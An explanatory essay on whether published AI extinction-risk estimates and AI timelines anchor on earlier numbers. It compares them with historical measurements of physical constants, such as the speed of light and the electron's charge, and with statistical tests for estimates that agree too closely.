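# Do Published AI Risk Estimates Anchor on Earlier Published Numbers?

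## AI risk estimates, and how one published number can influence the next

Researchers, company heads and professional forecasters publish two kinds of number about the future of artificial intelligence. An AI risk estimate, often called p(doom) for "probability of doom", is a stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a defined level of ability, usually given as a probability by some year or as a median year (the year by which the forecaster thinks arrival is as likely as not). Almost everyone who publishes a new number of either kind has seen earlier ones. This may make new numbers closer to the old ones than they would otherwise be, as seems to have happened with some measurements of physical constants. No study has directly settled whether it does.

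Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%, an estimate that drew wide attention in September 2026. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports his estimate and one of 10–20% from Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate and neural network pioneer. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said 25% a year earlier. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports on a panel surveyed in May and June 2026. The median expert on the panel put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 10% if AI progress is rapid.

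These numbers measure different things. Hubinger's is for extinction within ten years. Asked on stage for his p(doom), Amodei gave a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", as Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) records, and he named no date. The panel defines catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of the people alive within five years, and its 10% estimate is conditional on how AI progresses by 2030. If progress is slow, the median expert's estimate is 2%. The definition alone can change an estimate as much. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), a forecasting exercise that the same institute ran in 2022, the median AI expert gave a 12% chance of an AI catastrophe of that size by 2100 and a 3% chance of extinction.

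In a filmed question session in 2024, Hinton said that he personally thought the risk was above 50%, and that he got 10–20% by taking into account "the opinions of everybody I know". The higher number is his independent impression, which gives no weight to other people's conclusions, and the lower is his all-things-considered view, which does. Few people say which kind of estimate they are reporting, and some may not know. The mathematician Gowers (2026) admits in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that he finds it hard to separate what he has read from what he has thought up himself.

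Details also change when other people repeat a figure. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) restates Amodei's answer as a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) quotes Hubinger's "within the next decade" correctly, then changes it to "by 2030" a few lines later. *Does AI pose an existential risk?* (Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues, 2025) adds a three-decade horizon to Hinton's 10–20%, although Axios gives none.

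Timelines have the same problem. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (November 2026) all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. By this they mean roughly that a company would rather keep its AI researchers and fire all the human ones than have the best humans and no AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, based on a survey that spring, the median year was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. But that question was about AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional at nearly all the work in every non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The 2050 median also assumes that such AI arrives before 2100, which the median expert considered 80% likely.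 Someone who held exactly those median views would have an unconditional median in the late 2050s. The gap between 2027 and 2050 therefore reflects both real disagreement and a difference in the questions.

### Four forecasters who publish in turn

Suppose that Ahmed, Berg, Costa and Dunn each study the risk alone and arrive at 10%, 2%, 1% and 30%. If they all published these independent impressions, a reader would learn, correctly, that informed people differ by a factor of thirty. Now suppose that they publish one after another instead, and each reads the earlier estimates first.

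Suppose Ahmed publishes a 10% estimate of AI risk, and Berg, whose estimate was 2%, reads it and publishes 5%. If Ahmed has seen experiments that Berg has not, Berg is right to move. This is justified updating, which means moving towards someone else's number because it reflects evidence one lacks. But if Berg knows that Ahmed picked 10% off the cuff, as a round number for an interview, it gives Berg almost no information. Berg might still publish 5%, because 2% looks extreme next to 10%. This is anchoring, which means giving an answer closer to a number seen earlier than the information in that number justifies. The published record is the same in both cases. Real cases are presumably mixtures in which, for example, a move from 2% to 3% was justified and the rest was not.

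Costa's own estimate is 1%, but she sees published estimates of 10% and 5%, decides that two careful people are unlikely to both be so far off, and publishes 7%. Dunn, whose own estimate is 30%, sees three numbers between 5% and 10% and also publishes 7%. This is an information cascade, in which people follow earlier answers and stop adding their own evidence. Both may have acted reasonably, but their evidence pointed in opposite directions and no one else learned of it, so a fifth forecaster will see four estimates that roughly agree.

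In a citation cascade, only the first person needs to make a forecast. Suppose Ahmed publishes an estimate of 10%, Berg cites Ahmed, Costa cites Berg, and Dunn writes that several experts put the risk at 10%. The figure gains authority through repetition, although every citation traces back to Ahmed's estimate.

### Why estimates might agree

Four estimates could be similar because forecasters copied earlier numbers, because they shared evidence or a method, or because the people who publish estimates were already alike.

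The claim that forecasters copy one another's estimates still rests mostly on suspicion. The forum post *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* raises the possibility that people treat one another's timelines as independent when all the knowledge behind them comes from "the same (e.g.) ten people", but it offers no data. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor describe a more specific way that copying could happen. The XPT forecasting tournament rewarded participants for predicting one another's forecasts, because forecasts about 2100 can't be scored in time. Its medians are now public, so participants in a future tournament could start from those and adjust slightly. This is only a prediction, and the same essay quotes the XPT report's finding that few participants changed their minds,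 even though they were offered money for persuading others. People with settled views may be hard to influence, though newcomers might be easier.

Lifland and colleagues are a good example of shared evidence. Less than three months before their November forecast, the most bullish of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had given a superhuman AI researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Then METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. Lifland and colleagues name that report as the biggest single reason for their change. People who read the same surprising report ought to move in the same direction, and would do so in separate rooms. (These forecasters were not in separate rooms, so some mutual influence is possible as well.)

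Forecasters who never see each other's answers can still agree because they use the same method. If several assume that human-level AI needs about as much computation as a human brain, and that computation gets cheaper at a certain rate, their predicted dates will be close together, and a mistake in those assumptions will shift all the dates. Some methods also make it possible to copy earlier estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) collects risk forecasts from four AI models, each of which searches the web and reads sources before giving its odds, and could easily find earlier estimates that way. At launch the models still differed a good deal, from 1.5% to 7.5% for an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050.

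Selection can also make published estimates look alike, even when every author works honestly and alone. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that belief in AI's power to change the world is one of the main reasons people go into AI research, and that the forecasting community overlaps heavily with groups already worried about extinction. Someone who thinks the risk is one in a million has little reason to write a report about it. Public figures still range from below 0.01% to above 99%, so any influence from earlier numbers is only partial.

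All four explanations matter to anyone combining estimates. If the errors in *n* estimates have the same spread, and every pair of errors has correlation *r*, then the average is only as precise as that of *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent estimates. Ten estimates with a correlation of 0.5 therefore give a less precise average than two independent ones, and ten exact copies are no more precise than a single estimate. The formula holds whatever caused the correlation, but the remedy depends on the cause. Hiding earlier numbers from forecasters could stop copying and would recover what Costa and Dunn knew, but it would not correct errors from a bad report that everyone had read.

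### What physics can and cannot show

Physicists have found that measurements can follow earlier published values, a problem they call the bandwagon effect. The usual examples are the speed of light and the charge of the electron. Physical constants make a useful comparison for three reasons. Physicists publish each result with a stated error, so a reader can work out how far apart independent results should lie. Many laboratories measure the same constant, so a reader can notice under-dispersion, meaning results that agree more closely than expected from their stated errors. Decades later, better instruments give a far more precise value, which shows whether a whole cluster of earlier results sat to one side of it.

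Anchoring is much harder to detect in AI risk estimates than in measurements of the electron's charge. Nobody can run the century twice, so a second estimate is just another person's judgement about the same future. Most estimates come without a stated error, and it is hard to see what an honest one would be. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) quotes a BBC interview in which Hinton called 10% "not unreasonable" but added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". Without stated errors, we don't know how much the estimates should vary, so we can't tell whether a cluster is suspiciously tight. Waiting won't give us a better value either, because survival is compatible with a true risk of 1% and with one of 50%. Unlike the electron's charge, the risk also changes as companies and governments act.

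Timelines are closer to the physics case, since a well-defined milestone eventually has a date. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, AI experts and the public had all expected too little, with company leaders the main exception. Anchoring would produce a shared error like this, but so would everyone extrapolating from the same slower years.

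The comparison with physics may understate the danger of anchoring in one respect. A forecaster can match an earlier estimate just by typing a different number, whereas a physicist who wanted to match the accepted value still had to get that result from an instrument.

### Should these probabilities guide policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should not act on AI extinction probabilities. An insurer can justify a probability from past cases, but no past cases resemble extinction by AI. Astronomers can justify one for a giant asteroid impact because they have counted thousands of small impacts and can use physics to extend the pattern to large ones. There is no such theory for AI, so the estimates rest on personal judgement. In the XPT, the 75th percentile estimate among AI experts was at least a hundred times the 25th percentile estimate among superforecasters.

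They also argue that a track record can't show whose judgement to trust. Imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability of an event and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. The second may overstate a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. But few events have probabilities below 1%, and the penalty for overstating each one is small under the logarithmic scoring rule. It would therefore take around a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster would get the better score. That figure assumes that the two forecast different events. If they forecast the same events, around a hundred thousand forecasts would be enough, or about a thousand if every event also had a probability below 1%. Even a thousand is far more than anyone has for disasters.

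A reader commenting on the essay replies that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restricting AI is unnecessary. The same uncertainty applies to Narayanan and Kapoor's further belief that restrictions would make matters worse. They place the burden of proof on whoever wants to limit people's freedom. That is a view about political legitimacy, and someone who thinks the burden lies with the companies building the technology will not accept it.

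Gowers argues that there is reason to act even without a precise estimate, because cutting the risk of extinction by even 0.1% would save over eight million lives in expectation. This only partly avoids the need for estimates, since one still has to know that a measure would cut the risk by 0.1%, and not by a millionth of that, or raise it. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this type of reasoning to Pascal's wager, where a large enough stake outweighs any doubt about the odds. The comparison seems unfair to someone who thinks the risk is several per cent, but that estimate is itself in dispute.

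Ezra Karger of the Forecasting Research Institute gives a more modest defence in 80,000 Hours' podcast interview *#200*. Economists have surveyed professional forecasters about inflation and growth since the 1960s, and he wants a similar record for existential risks, to show how beliefs about them change over time. A government could learn something from a rise in a panel's median even if the level was badly off, but only if events caused the rise. If the panellists had raised their estimates because somebody famous published a higher number, the record would mostly reflect publicity.

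## Physical constants whose measured values stayed close to earlier ones

The speed of light is the best-documented case in physics of new measurements staying close to earlier ones. In 1929 Albert Michelson began a new measurement near Laguna Beach, California, by bouncing light off a rotating mirror to a fixed mirror and back. The rotating mirror turned slightly during the light's trip, which shifted the returning image, and the speed could be calculated from the shift. Michelson died early in the work. His collaborators Pease and Pearson continued it, and in 1935 they published a speed of 299,774 km/s, based on almost 3,000 observations.

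Other physicists then got nearly the same value for the speed of light by a different technique. Isaac (2022), in *Escape from Zanzibar*, lists 299,771 ± 15 km/s from Anderson in 1937, 299,771 ± 10 from Hüttel in 1940 and 299,776 ± 14 from Anderson in 1941. These three measurements and the earlier one lay within 5 km/s of one another, although the three had stated errors of 10 km/s or more. Raymond Birge, a Berkeley physicist who compiled standard values of the constants, recommended 299,776 ± 4 in a survey dated August 1941. Today's value is 299,792.458, so his was about 16 km/s too low, or four times its stated error.

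Measurements of the speed of light moved away from the earlier cluster after the Second World War. Essen published 299,793 ± 9 km/s in 1947, and by 1950 Bergstrand had measured 299,792.7 ± 0.25. Some of the pressure to revise the value came from outside the laboratory. British engineers running Oboe, a radar system that guided bombers by timing signals between an aircraft and two ground stations, found that the official speed gave wrong distances and that 299,787.6 worked better. Carl Aslakson, who was adapting a similar American system for surveying, looked for a fault in his equipment and calculations. As a last resort, he calculated the speed of light from distances he already knew and got 299,792.4. He then learned that Mary Jane Camplair of the Army Map Service had analysed the same discrepancy separately, and her correction implied 299,792.3. Both results could have contained errors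 from the radar system they shared, but neither Aslakson nor Camplair had been trying to match the other's number.

In 1986, Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff placed this episode in a longer series by plotting measurements of the speed of light from 1875 to 1958. Jeng writes in *A selected history of expectation bias in physics* that the results on this graph stay around one value for years and then jump to another, often many error bars away. Birge had already noticed the earlier of the two jumps. Bokulich and Bocchi, in *Kuhn's '5th Law of Thermodynamics'*, report his calculation that five measurements from before 1907 averaged 299,873 km/s, nearly 100 km/s above the average of the eight later ones, though the measurements within each group agreed well. A few physicists concluded that light was slowing down, or that its speed rose and fell in a cycle. As late as 1955, Scientific American's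 *The Speed of Light* said that the speed "may even have changed in the past 20 years".

Copying could explain why Anderson and Hüttel agreed with Pease and Pearson's 1935 result, but not the 1935 result itself. In 1929 Birge had recommended an earlier value of Michelson's for the speed of light, 299,796 ± 4 km/s, which was correct to within its stated error. Pease and Pearson's value was 22 km/s lower. The agreement on a wrong value therefore began with a measurement that departed from the accepted one.

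Birge did much to make their number attractive. In 1934 he published a value of 299,776 ± 4 km/s, based partly on their preliminary data, before Anderson or Hüttel had published. He also produced the error of ±6 km/s usually given for the 1935 result, by separating "good" observations from "bad" ones and counting only the spread of the good ones. The spread of all the data was ±13.3 km/s, and the true speed differs from the 1935 result by less than one and a half times that. Time's *Fastest Thing* mentioned unexplained variations of up to twelve miles (19 km) per second between individual runs, a reason for doubt that someone who saw only Birge's recommended value would have missed.

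### Einstein's g-factor and the decay of kaons

The recorded measurements of the speed of light agree, but they don't show what any experimenter would have reported without knowing the others' results. The work of one physicist, Samuel Barnett, allows something close to a before-and-after comparison.

In 1915 Einstein and de Haas measured the electron's g-factor, a number relating its magnetism to its angular momentum. Their model led them to expect 1, and they found 1.02 ± 0.10. The correct value is about 2, so they were wrong by nearly ten times their stated error. Barnett had meanwhile found 2.0 and 2.3 in two sets of experiments. Jeng writes that after Barnett heard about Einstein and de Haas's result, he repeated his experiments, reported a value between 1.1 and 1.4, and said that 1.0 was within his errors. Other groups later got values closer to 2. De Haas got 1.2, 1.11 and 1.55 in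 three further experiments up to 1923.

Einstein and de Haas were following a theory, whereas Barnett moved towards their measurement, which is much closer to what an AI forecaster might do after reading a famous person's estimate. This is only one case, and Barnett may have changed his apparatus for reasons that seemed good to him. It was also not foolish to give weight to a careful experiment by Einstein. But a physicist's measurement, like a forecaster's independent impression, is supposed to be formed without deferring to other people's results. If Barnett's second result was partly shaped by deference to Einstein and de Haas, anyone who averaged the two results was counting theirs more than once.

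A later case is η+− ("eta plus-minus"), which measures how far nature violates CP symmetry. If that symmetry held, physics would look the same after swapping particles for antiparticles and reflecting everything in a mirror. Physicists measure η+− by comparing how two types of neutral kaon, a short-lived particle, decay into pairs of charged pions. Before 1973 its accepted size was about 0.00195, with a stated error of 0.00003. Henrion and Fischhoff's *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants*, reprinted in 2002, notes that the six measurements before 1973 agreed reasonably well. Later, more accurate measurements differed from the earlier average by about seven standard deviations. Allan Franklin, a historian of physics, drew attention to the shift in 1984 but could not explain it by anything in the experimental procedures.

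The lack of a known explanation makes copying more plausible, but only by elimination. The six groups could also have shared a fault that nobody has identified, and the electron's charge shows how easily that can happen.

### Feynman's story about the electron's charge

Robert Millikan measured the electron's charge by watching charged oil drops move through air, and got a value that was slightly too low. According to Richard Feynman, later physicists each published a value a little higher than the last, until they reached the right one. He said they looked for errors when a result was far above Millikan's, but "didn't look so hard" when it was close.

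He gave no source for this story of physicists trusting an earlier number too much. It has nevertheless spread through a citation cascade and become a standard example of bias in science, usually told without the measurements. SciPython's *Measurements of the electron charge over time* (2021) collects the values that its writer could track down. The experimental values are below, excluding reviews and Millikan's 1917 repetition of his own figure. Today's value is 1.6022 in the same units.

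| Year | Experimenter | Method | Charge (10⁻¹⁹ C) | Difference from today's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1913 | Millikan | Oil drops | 1.5920 ± 0.0030 | −0.0102 |
| 1928 | Wadlund | X-rays | 1.5924 ± 0.0023 | −0.0098 |
| 1929 | Bäcklin | X-rays | 1.5988 ± 0.0048 | −0.0034 |
| 1931 | Bearden | X-rays | 1.6031 ± 0.0010 | +0.0009 |
| 1935 | Bäcklin | X-rays | 1.6028 ± 0.0008 | +0.0006 |
| 1935 | Bearden | X-rays | 1.6023 ± 0.0002 | +0.0001 |
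| 1935 | Söderman | X-rays | 1.6030 ± 0.0010 | +0.0008 |
| 1936 | Kellström | Oil drops, new air viscosity | 1.6071 ± 0.0037 | +0.0049 |
| 1936 | Bäcklin and Flemberg | Oil drops | 1.5850 ± 0.0027 | −0.0172 |
| 1937 | von Friesen | Electron diffraction | 1.5998 ± 0.0017 | −0.0024 |

Measured values of the electron's charge did not rise gradually over a long period. Wadlund's value, published fifteen years after Millikan's first result, was almost identical to it. A year later, Bäcklin's was two-thirds of the way from Wadlund's to the modern value, and by 1931 Bearden's was above the modern value. The only later oil-drop experiment that did not use a new value for the viscosity of air, in 1936, gave a result even lower than Millikan's.

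Most of the change came with the X-ray method. Millikan calculated each oil drop's size, and from that its charge, using the speed at which it fell and the viscosity of air, but his figure for the viscosity was wrong. Anyone who repeated his experiment with the same figure would have got roughly the same low charge, even without having seen his answer. The X-ray method, which does not involve air, uses the wavelength of X-rays to find the spacing of atoms in a crystal, then the number of atoms in a known mass, and from that the charge. DavePhD, a contributor to the question site Skeptics Stack Exchange, says Feynman's story is not true and quotes a 1935 review article as a better account. According to the review, physicists in 1929 generally trusted Millikan's value to one part in a thousand. Six years later they had two rival values, Millikan's and the X-ray one, which differed by more than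 seven parts in a thousand. DavePhD adds that by then they had also realised that Millikan's viscosity figure was wrong.

Some of Feynman's account could still be right. Wadlund's result is hard to explain by the viscosity error, because he used X-rays and the error should not have affected him directly. Yet his value was within 0.0004 of Millikan's and more than four times his stated error below the modern value. SciPython counts only two experiments without oil drops that look tied to Millikan's value, and the other one's error bar reaches the modern value, so Wadlund's is the only good candidate for copying. Feynman was also describing how hard people looked for mistakes before they published, which a list of published results can't show. Checking that would require their notebooks, including those of anyone who got a high value in the 1920s and gave up on it.

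### How honest corrections can produce a wrong answer

All of these cases could have happened without anyone inventing a number. Ernest Lawrence, a colleague of Birge's who had spent his career building instruments, explained to him that a precise apparatus has many faults at first and gives results far from the accepted value. According to Lawrence, the experimenter finds and removes the faults one at a time until the result is close to the accepted value, and then stops looking.

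Suppose that the true value of a constant is 100 but the accepted value is 95. A physicist's new apparatus has four faults, which shift the result by +5, +3, −4 and −2, so it first gives 102. That seems too high, so she looks for a reason, finds and fixes the +5 fault, and gets 97. She keeps looking, fixes the +3 fault and gets 94. This is close to the accepted value, so she publishes, with the other two faults still in place. Both corrections were right, but they moved her result from 2 above the true value to 6 below it. If the accepted value had been 107, she might have fixed the −4 fault, reached 106 and stopped.

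The historian Peter Galison suggests a slightly different version for Einstein and de Haas, in which they may have corrected the faults that pushed g up and left alone those that pushed it down. The bias would then come from which faults they corrected, not from when they stopped. Physicists can also be selective about data. Millikan wrote that his published oil drops included every drop he had studied over 60 consecutive days, but his notebook shows he left some out. In many cases the equipment had failed or the drop had not passed a consistency check. Jeng says Millikan excluded a few because their charge was too far from the value he believed was correct.

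Direct evidence of selective checking is rare, because people seldom record what they didn't check. The best example in Jeng's survey is the first measurement of the pressure of light, by Nichols and Hull, which agreed with Maxwell's theory to within 1%. Other physicists later checked the calculations and found a wrong constant, logarithms to the wrong base and several unit errors. Correcting these increased the disagreement to 10%. Nichols and Hull would probably have found some of the mistakes if their first answer had been 10% off.

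Psychologists have measured the tendency more directly. Robert Rosenthal reviewed 21 studies, covering about 140,000 observations, in which human observers' records could be checked against a machine's. About two-thirds of the recording errors favoured the observer's hypothesis, compared with the half expected from unbiased observers. *Under What Conditions Does Theory Obstruct Research Progress?* (Greenwald, Leippe and colleagues, 1986) describes the same tendency at the level of whole studies, in which researchers revise their procedures until they get the result that their theory predicts.

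Anyone who calculates an AI timeline from a set of assumptions can make Lawrence's mistake. If most of their colleagues say 2040 and their model gives 2150, they will check the inputs, and may well find a real error. They have less reason to check if the model also gives 2040.

A correction towards the accepted value isn't in itself evidence of bias, because the correction may be a good one. Rosa and Dorsey's 1907 measurement of the speed of light originally gave 299,710 km/s. Birge pointed out that they had used the wrong definition of the ohm, and his correction raised their result to 299,790, which was in "beautiful agreement" with Michelson and within 3 km/s of the true value. Isaac notes that Anderson's first result and Hüttel's, originally published as 299,764 and 299,768, both rose to 299,771 when corrected, as Birge had recommended, for the passage of light through air. That correction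 was sound physics, and it moved both results closer to the true value as well as to the one Birge preferred.

### Overconfidence without copying

Physicists also understate their errors, which looks similar in a graph to staying close to earlier values but has a different cause. Henrion and Fischhoff compared the reported values of several constants with their stated errors. The stated errors were too small for every constant except the absolute ohm, where results agreed too well. The statistician Youden also wrote, in *Systematic errors in physical constants*, that when two laboratories measured the same constant, the difference between their results was "almost always a large multiple" of the error that either had estimated.

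When measured values scatter more widely than their stated errors, the experimenters were overconfident about their precision. By itself, this is evidence against copying, which tends to make values scatter too little. For example, measurements of Newton's gravitational constant still scatter much more widely than their stated errors, so the experimenters are not all adjusting their results towards one number.

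A jump in a graph of measured values can occur because laboratories copied earlier results or because they worked independently but understated their errors. In both cases, a later and better value will often fall outside the old error bars. The pattern before the jump should differ, since independent errors usually scatter on both sides of the true value, while copied results cluster on one side. Results that share a faulty input also cluster on one side, as oil-drop measurements did. The speed of light between 1935 and 1941 is a stronger case for copying than the electron's charge because Pease and Pearson's rotating mirror had little in common with the electrical shutters that Anderson and Hüttel used. Bergstrand later used the same kind of shutter over a path of several kilometres and got a high value, so the shutter itself did not force a low one.

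Error bars can also be narrow for an innocent reason. Grégis (2018), in *Assessing accuracy in measurement*, traces the recommended values of Planck's constant from 1941 onwards. They converge overall, but sometimes jump so far that successive error bars don't overlap, as between 1950 and 1952. Wider error bars could have prevented this, but the physicists responsible deliberately published narrow ones, reasoning that these expose disagreements sooner and so help people find mistakes. On this account, some of the jumps result from that policy.

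The astrophysicist Koberlein, answering a claim that the speed of light really fell in the 1930s, points out that the figures behind the claim are recommended values, which committees and compilers put together from experiments. Successive compilers often use many of the same experiments, so their figures can stay close together for years even if no experimenter has copied anyone. Two lists of AI risk estimates that draw on the same dozen people can also be close without any copying.

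It is hard to say how often measurements of physical constants have been biased toward earlier values. People remember the speed of light and η+− because their measurements went badly wrong. The Particle Data Group, which compiles the measured properties of particles, publishes graphs of how its averages have changed, and says they mostly show "a dull progression toward greater precision". *Scientific progress goes zig-zag* (2016) disagrees, because several values have moved far outside their original errors. It also concedes that the error bars show one standard deviation, and even correctly estimated bars of that size miss the true value about a third of the time. The Group was more concerned in 1980, when it warned of "a psychological danger" in publishing tables of right answers and said that the old joke about experimenters who fight their errors until they agree with previous results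 "contains a germ of truth".

*Scientific progress goes zig-zag* also uses a simple model to show how long a first impression lasts. Someone estimates an average but gives double weight to the first nine observations. After *n* observations, those nine carry 18/(*n* + 9) of the total weight, instead of the 9/*n* they would carry if all counted equally. That is 46% instead of 30% at 30 observations, and 6% instead of 3% at 300, so the distortion fades as long as new data keep coming.

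### Was it reasonable to follow the accepted value?

Some philosophers of science think that the physicists who stayed close to earlier values acted more sensibly than Feynman's story implies. Isaac's title refers to an old joke among measurement scientists. A retired captain in Zanzibar fires a gun at noon by a watch that he sets from the watchmaker's clock, and the watchmaker sets his clocks by the gun, so the two agree perfectly but could both be wrong. Isaac argues that scientists can escape this kind of circularity by relying on precision, meaning how closely repeated measurements by the same procedure agree, because they can assess it without any theory about what the answer should be. On his reading, physicists in the late 1930s trusted Pease and Pearson's result because it seemed the most precise available, and abandoned it when Aslakson and Bergstrand got more precise results.

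If so, following the 1935 value was justified updating, but only partly, because much of that apparent precision came from Birge's decision to set aside the "bad" observations. Physicists who relied on his ±6 gave the result more weight than the full data supported, even if they reasoned perfectly from what they had read. Precision can't justify AI risk estimates in the same way, because a forecaster who answers 10% every time is very precise in Isaac's sense but may only be remembering the previous answer.

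Bokulich and Bocchi recount a joke by Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, that the fifth law of thermodynamics is that "no experiment gives quite the expected numerical result". Every experimenter therefore has to decide when a disagreement is small enough to ignore. Kuhn thought that a new instrument must inevitably be tested by whether its results agree with what physicists already accept. Someone whose thermometer shows water boiling at 80 °C at sea level should suspect the thermometer. Kuhn warned that measurements could become self-fulfilling prophecies, but he also thought scientists needed exact expectations to notice a real anomaly. His argument is convincing when the expectation rests on a great deal of independent evidence, but much less so when it rests on one recent measurement or one well-known person's p(doom).

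Beauchemin and Staley (2026), in *Uncertainty*, treat the search for errors as part of measurement, whether or not it ends in a stated error. They compare three early measurements of the speed of light. In 1728, James Bradley discussed the limits of his instrument but did not calculate the resulting error in the speed. In 1849, Hippolyte Fizeau averaged 28 measurements and varied the conditions, but stated no error. Alfred Cornu repeated Fizeau's method in the 1870s and devoted 75 pages of his report just to errors in the method. They argue that all three were doing the same kind of work, and that reporting it let other scientists judge whether the result was good enough for a given purpose.

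Cornu's case shows that an error search needn't end in the way Lawrence described. Cornu decided in advance that he wanted a precision of 0.1%, then argued for each source of error that it was too small to prevent this, so his reason to stop did not depend on anyone else's answer. His published value, 300,400 ± 300 km/s, was still about 600 km/s too high, or twice his stated error. But a reader can follow what he checked and why he thought it was enough, which is seldom possible with a published p(doom).

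## Statistical signs that estimates were not made independently

Independent measurements of the same quantity should disagree by about as much as their stated errors predict. Physicists check this with the chi-squared test. They take each result's distance from the average of all the results, divide it by that result's stated error, and square it. Chi-squared is the sum of these squares.

A typical result is about one stated error from the truth, so each one should add about 1 to the total. The expected total is one less than the number of results, because the average is calculated from those same results and so falls in the middle of them. Statisticians call this number the degrees of freedom.

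Suppose five laboratories measure a rod, each with a stated error of 2 mm, and get 97, 102, 101, 101 and 99 mm. These results differ from their average of 100 mm by 1.5, 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 stated errors. The sum of the squares of these differences, called chi-squared, is 4, which equals the number of degrees of freedom. If the laboratories had instead got 94, 106, 100, 103 and 97 mm, chi-squared would be 22.5. Correctly stated errors that follow a bell curve would produce a chi-squared that high about once in 6,000 times, so the laboratories would probably have understated their errors.

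If the five laboratories had got 99, 101, 100, 100 and 100, chi-squared would be only 0.5, and a value that low should occur less than 3% of the time. Results that vary less than expected are called under-dispersed. The laboratories may have overstated their uncertainty, or they may not have worked independently.

### Results that agree too well

Measurements of B meson lifetimes are a real example of under-dispersion. B mesons are short-lived particles that can be charged or neutral. Roodman (2003), in *Blind Analysis in Particle Physics*, lists 14 measurements of the ratio between the charged and neutral lifetimes, with an average of 1.073. Chi-squared is 4.5 for 13 degrees of freedom, and a value that low should occur only 1.5% of the time. Roodman calls the agreement suspicious but says it doesn't count against any individual result.

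A chi-squared this low may also be luck. Particle physicists measure so many quantities that someone looking for a suspicious one will find it. *Not Normal* (Bailey, 2016) analysed 864 quantities from particle physics. About 13 of them would have a chi-squared this low even if all the stated errors were correct and all the measurements were independent.

The results for the absolute ohm are harder to dismiss as luck, because Henrion and Fischhoff found them among a small number of constants. Experimenters compared the ohm as defined from basic physical units with the ohm maintained by the US National Bureau of Standards, and they knew the ratio should be one if every calibration was right. Jeng reports that the results were so close to one that the chance of such agreement was only 1 in 200, and concludes that the experimenters had biased their work towards the answer they expected. But they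 expected that answer because of how the ohm is defined, so this is evidence that expectations can bias measurements, not that earlier publications biased these ones.

We could not tell from even a far smaller probability how the bias arose. The statistician Ronald Fisher re-examined Gregor Mendel's experiments on heredity in peas and found that only a few experiments in 100,000 would match the theory so closely. Many people took this as proof of fraud. Jeng mentions the more innocent possibilities that Mendel unconsciously favoured his theory when a pea was hard to classify, or that he stopped counting once the ratio looked right.

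### Two models of copying

Suppose that every physicist publishes a mixture of their own result and one famous earlier number, the anchor:

published result = (1 − *w*) × own result + *w* × anchor

The weight *w* is 0 for someone who ignores the anchor and 1 for someone who repeats it. If everyone uses the same weight and leaves their stated error unchanged, every gap between two results is multiplied by (1 − *w*). Chi-squared is calculated from the squares of these gaps, so its expected value is multiplied by (1 − *w*)².

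For the B-meson measurements, reducing chi-squared from an expected 13 to 4.5 requires (1 − *w*)² = 4.5/13 = 0.346, so the weight *w* is about 0.41. This is only an illustration, since nobody has shown that these physicists copied at all. Chi-squared also varies so much by chance that a value of 4.5 would be unsurprising for any weight between about 0.13 and 0.55.

Stated errors that were 1.7 times too large would have the same effect without any copying. Physicists often summarise how well results agree by the square root of chi-squared per degree of freedom, called the Birge ratio. For the B mesons it is 0.59. Europhysics News (1987) describes the usual procedure of multiplying all the errors by this ratio to bring chi-squared to its expected value, and warns that this is hard to justify when the data come from unrelated sources. For the B mesons it would cut every error by about 40%, which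 would be sensible if the physicists had been too cautious, but if they had copied, their results would look more precise because of the copying.

The value of the anchor does not affect chi-squared, because the test compares results only with their own average. If the true value is 100, the anchor is 90 and *w* is 0.41, the published results will average about 96, however many people contribute estimates, and chi-squared will be just as low as if the anchor were correct.

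The error shrinks with each new result if each physicist is drawn towards the previous result instead of a fixed one. Suppose the true value is 100, the first published result is 90 and *w* is 0.6. Ignoring random error, the second physicist gets 100 but publishes 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 90 = 94. The third publishes 96.4 and the fourth 97.8. The initial error of 10 falls to 6, then 3.6, then 2.2, and after *n* steps it is *w*ⁿ times its original size. Feynman described this gradual climb for the electron's charge, although the real measurements didn't follow it. The signs of this pattern are a drift in one direction and better agreement between results published close together in time than between results published far apart.

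Copying earlier estimates does not necessarily bias the average. *The Bandwagon Effect* (2022) models people who rate an item after seeing earlier ratings, and finds that the average rating is still correct in expectation because the early raters are unbiased. But the average may not become more accurate as more people take part, as it usually would. In the extreme case, everyone after the first person follows the earlier ratings completely, and the error never shrinks. There is only one history of published AI risk estimates, so an error in the early ones could persist even if it was equally likely to have gone in the other direction.

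### How a cascade starts and how it breaks

Economists have shown that an information cascade can begin even among people who weigh the evidence perfectly. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change in Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) describes cascades in which each person's best choice is to follow those who went first. Abhijit Banerjee published a similar model in the same year, and both models describe anchoring.

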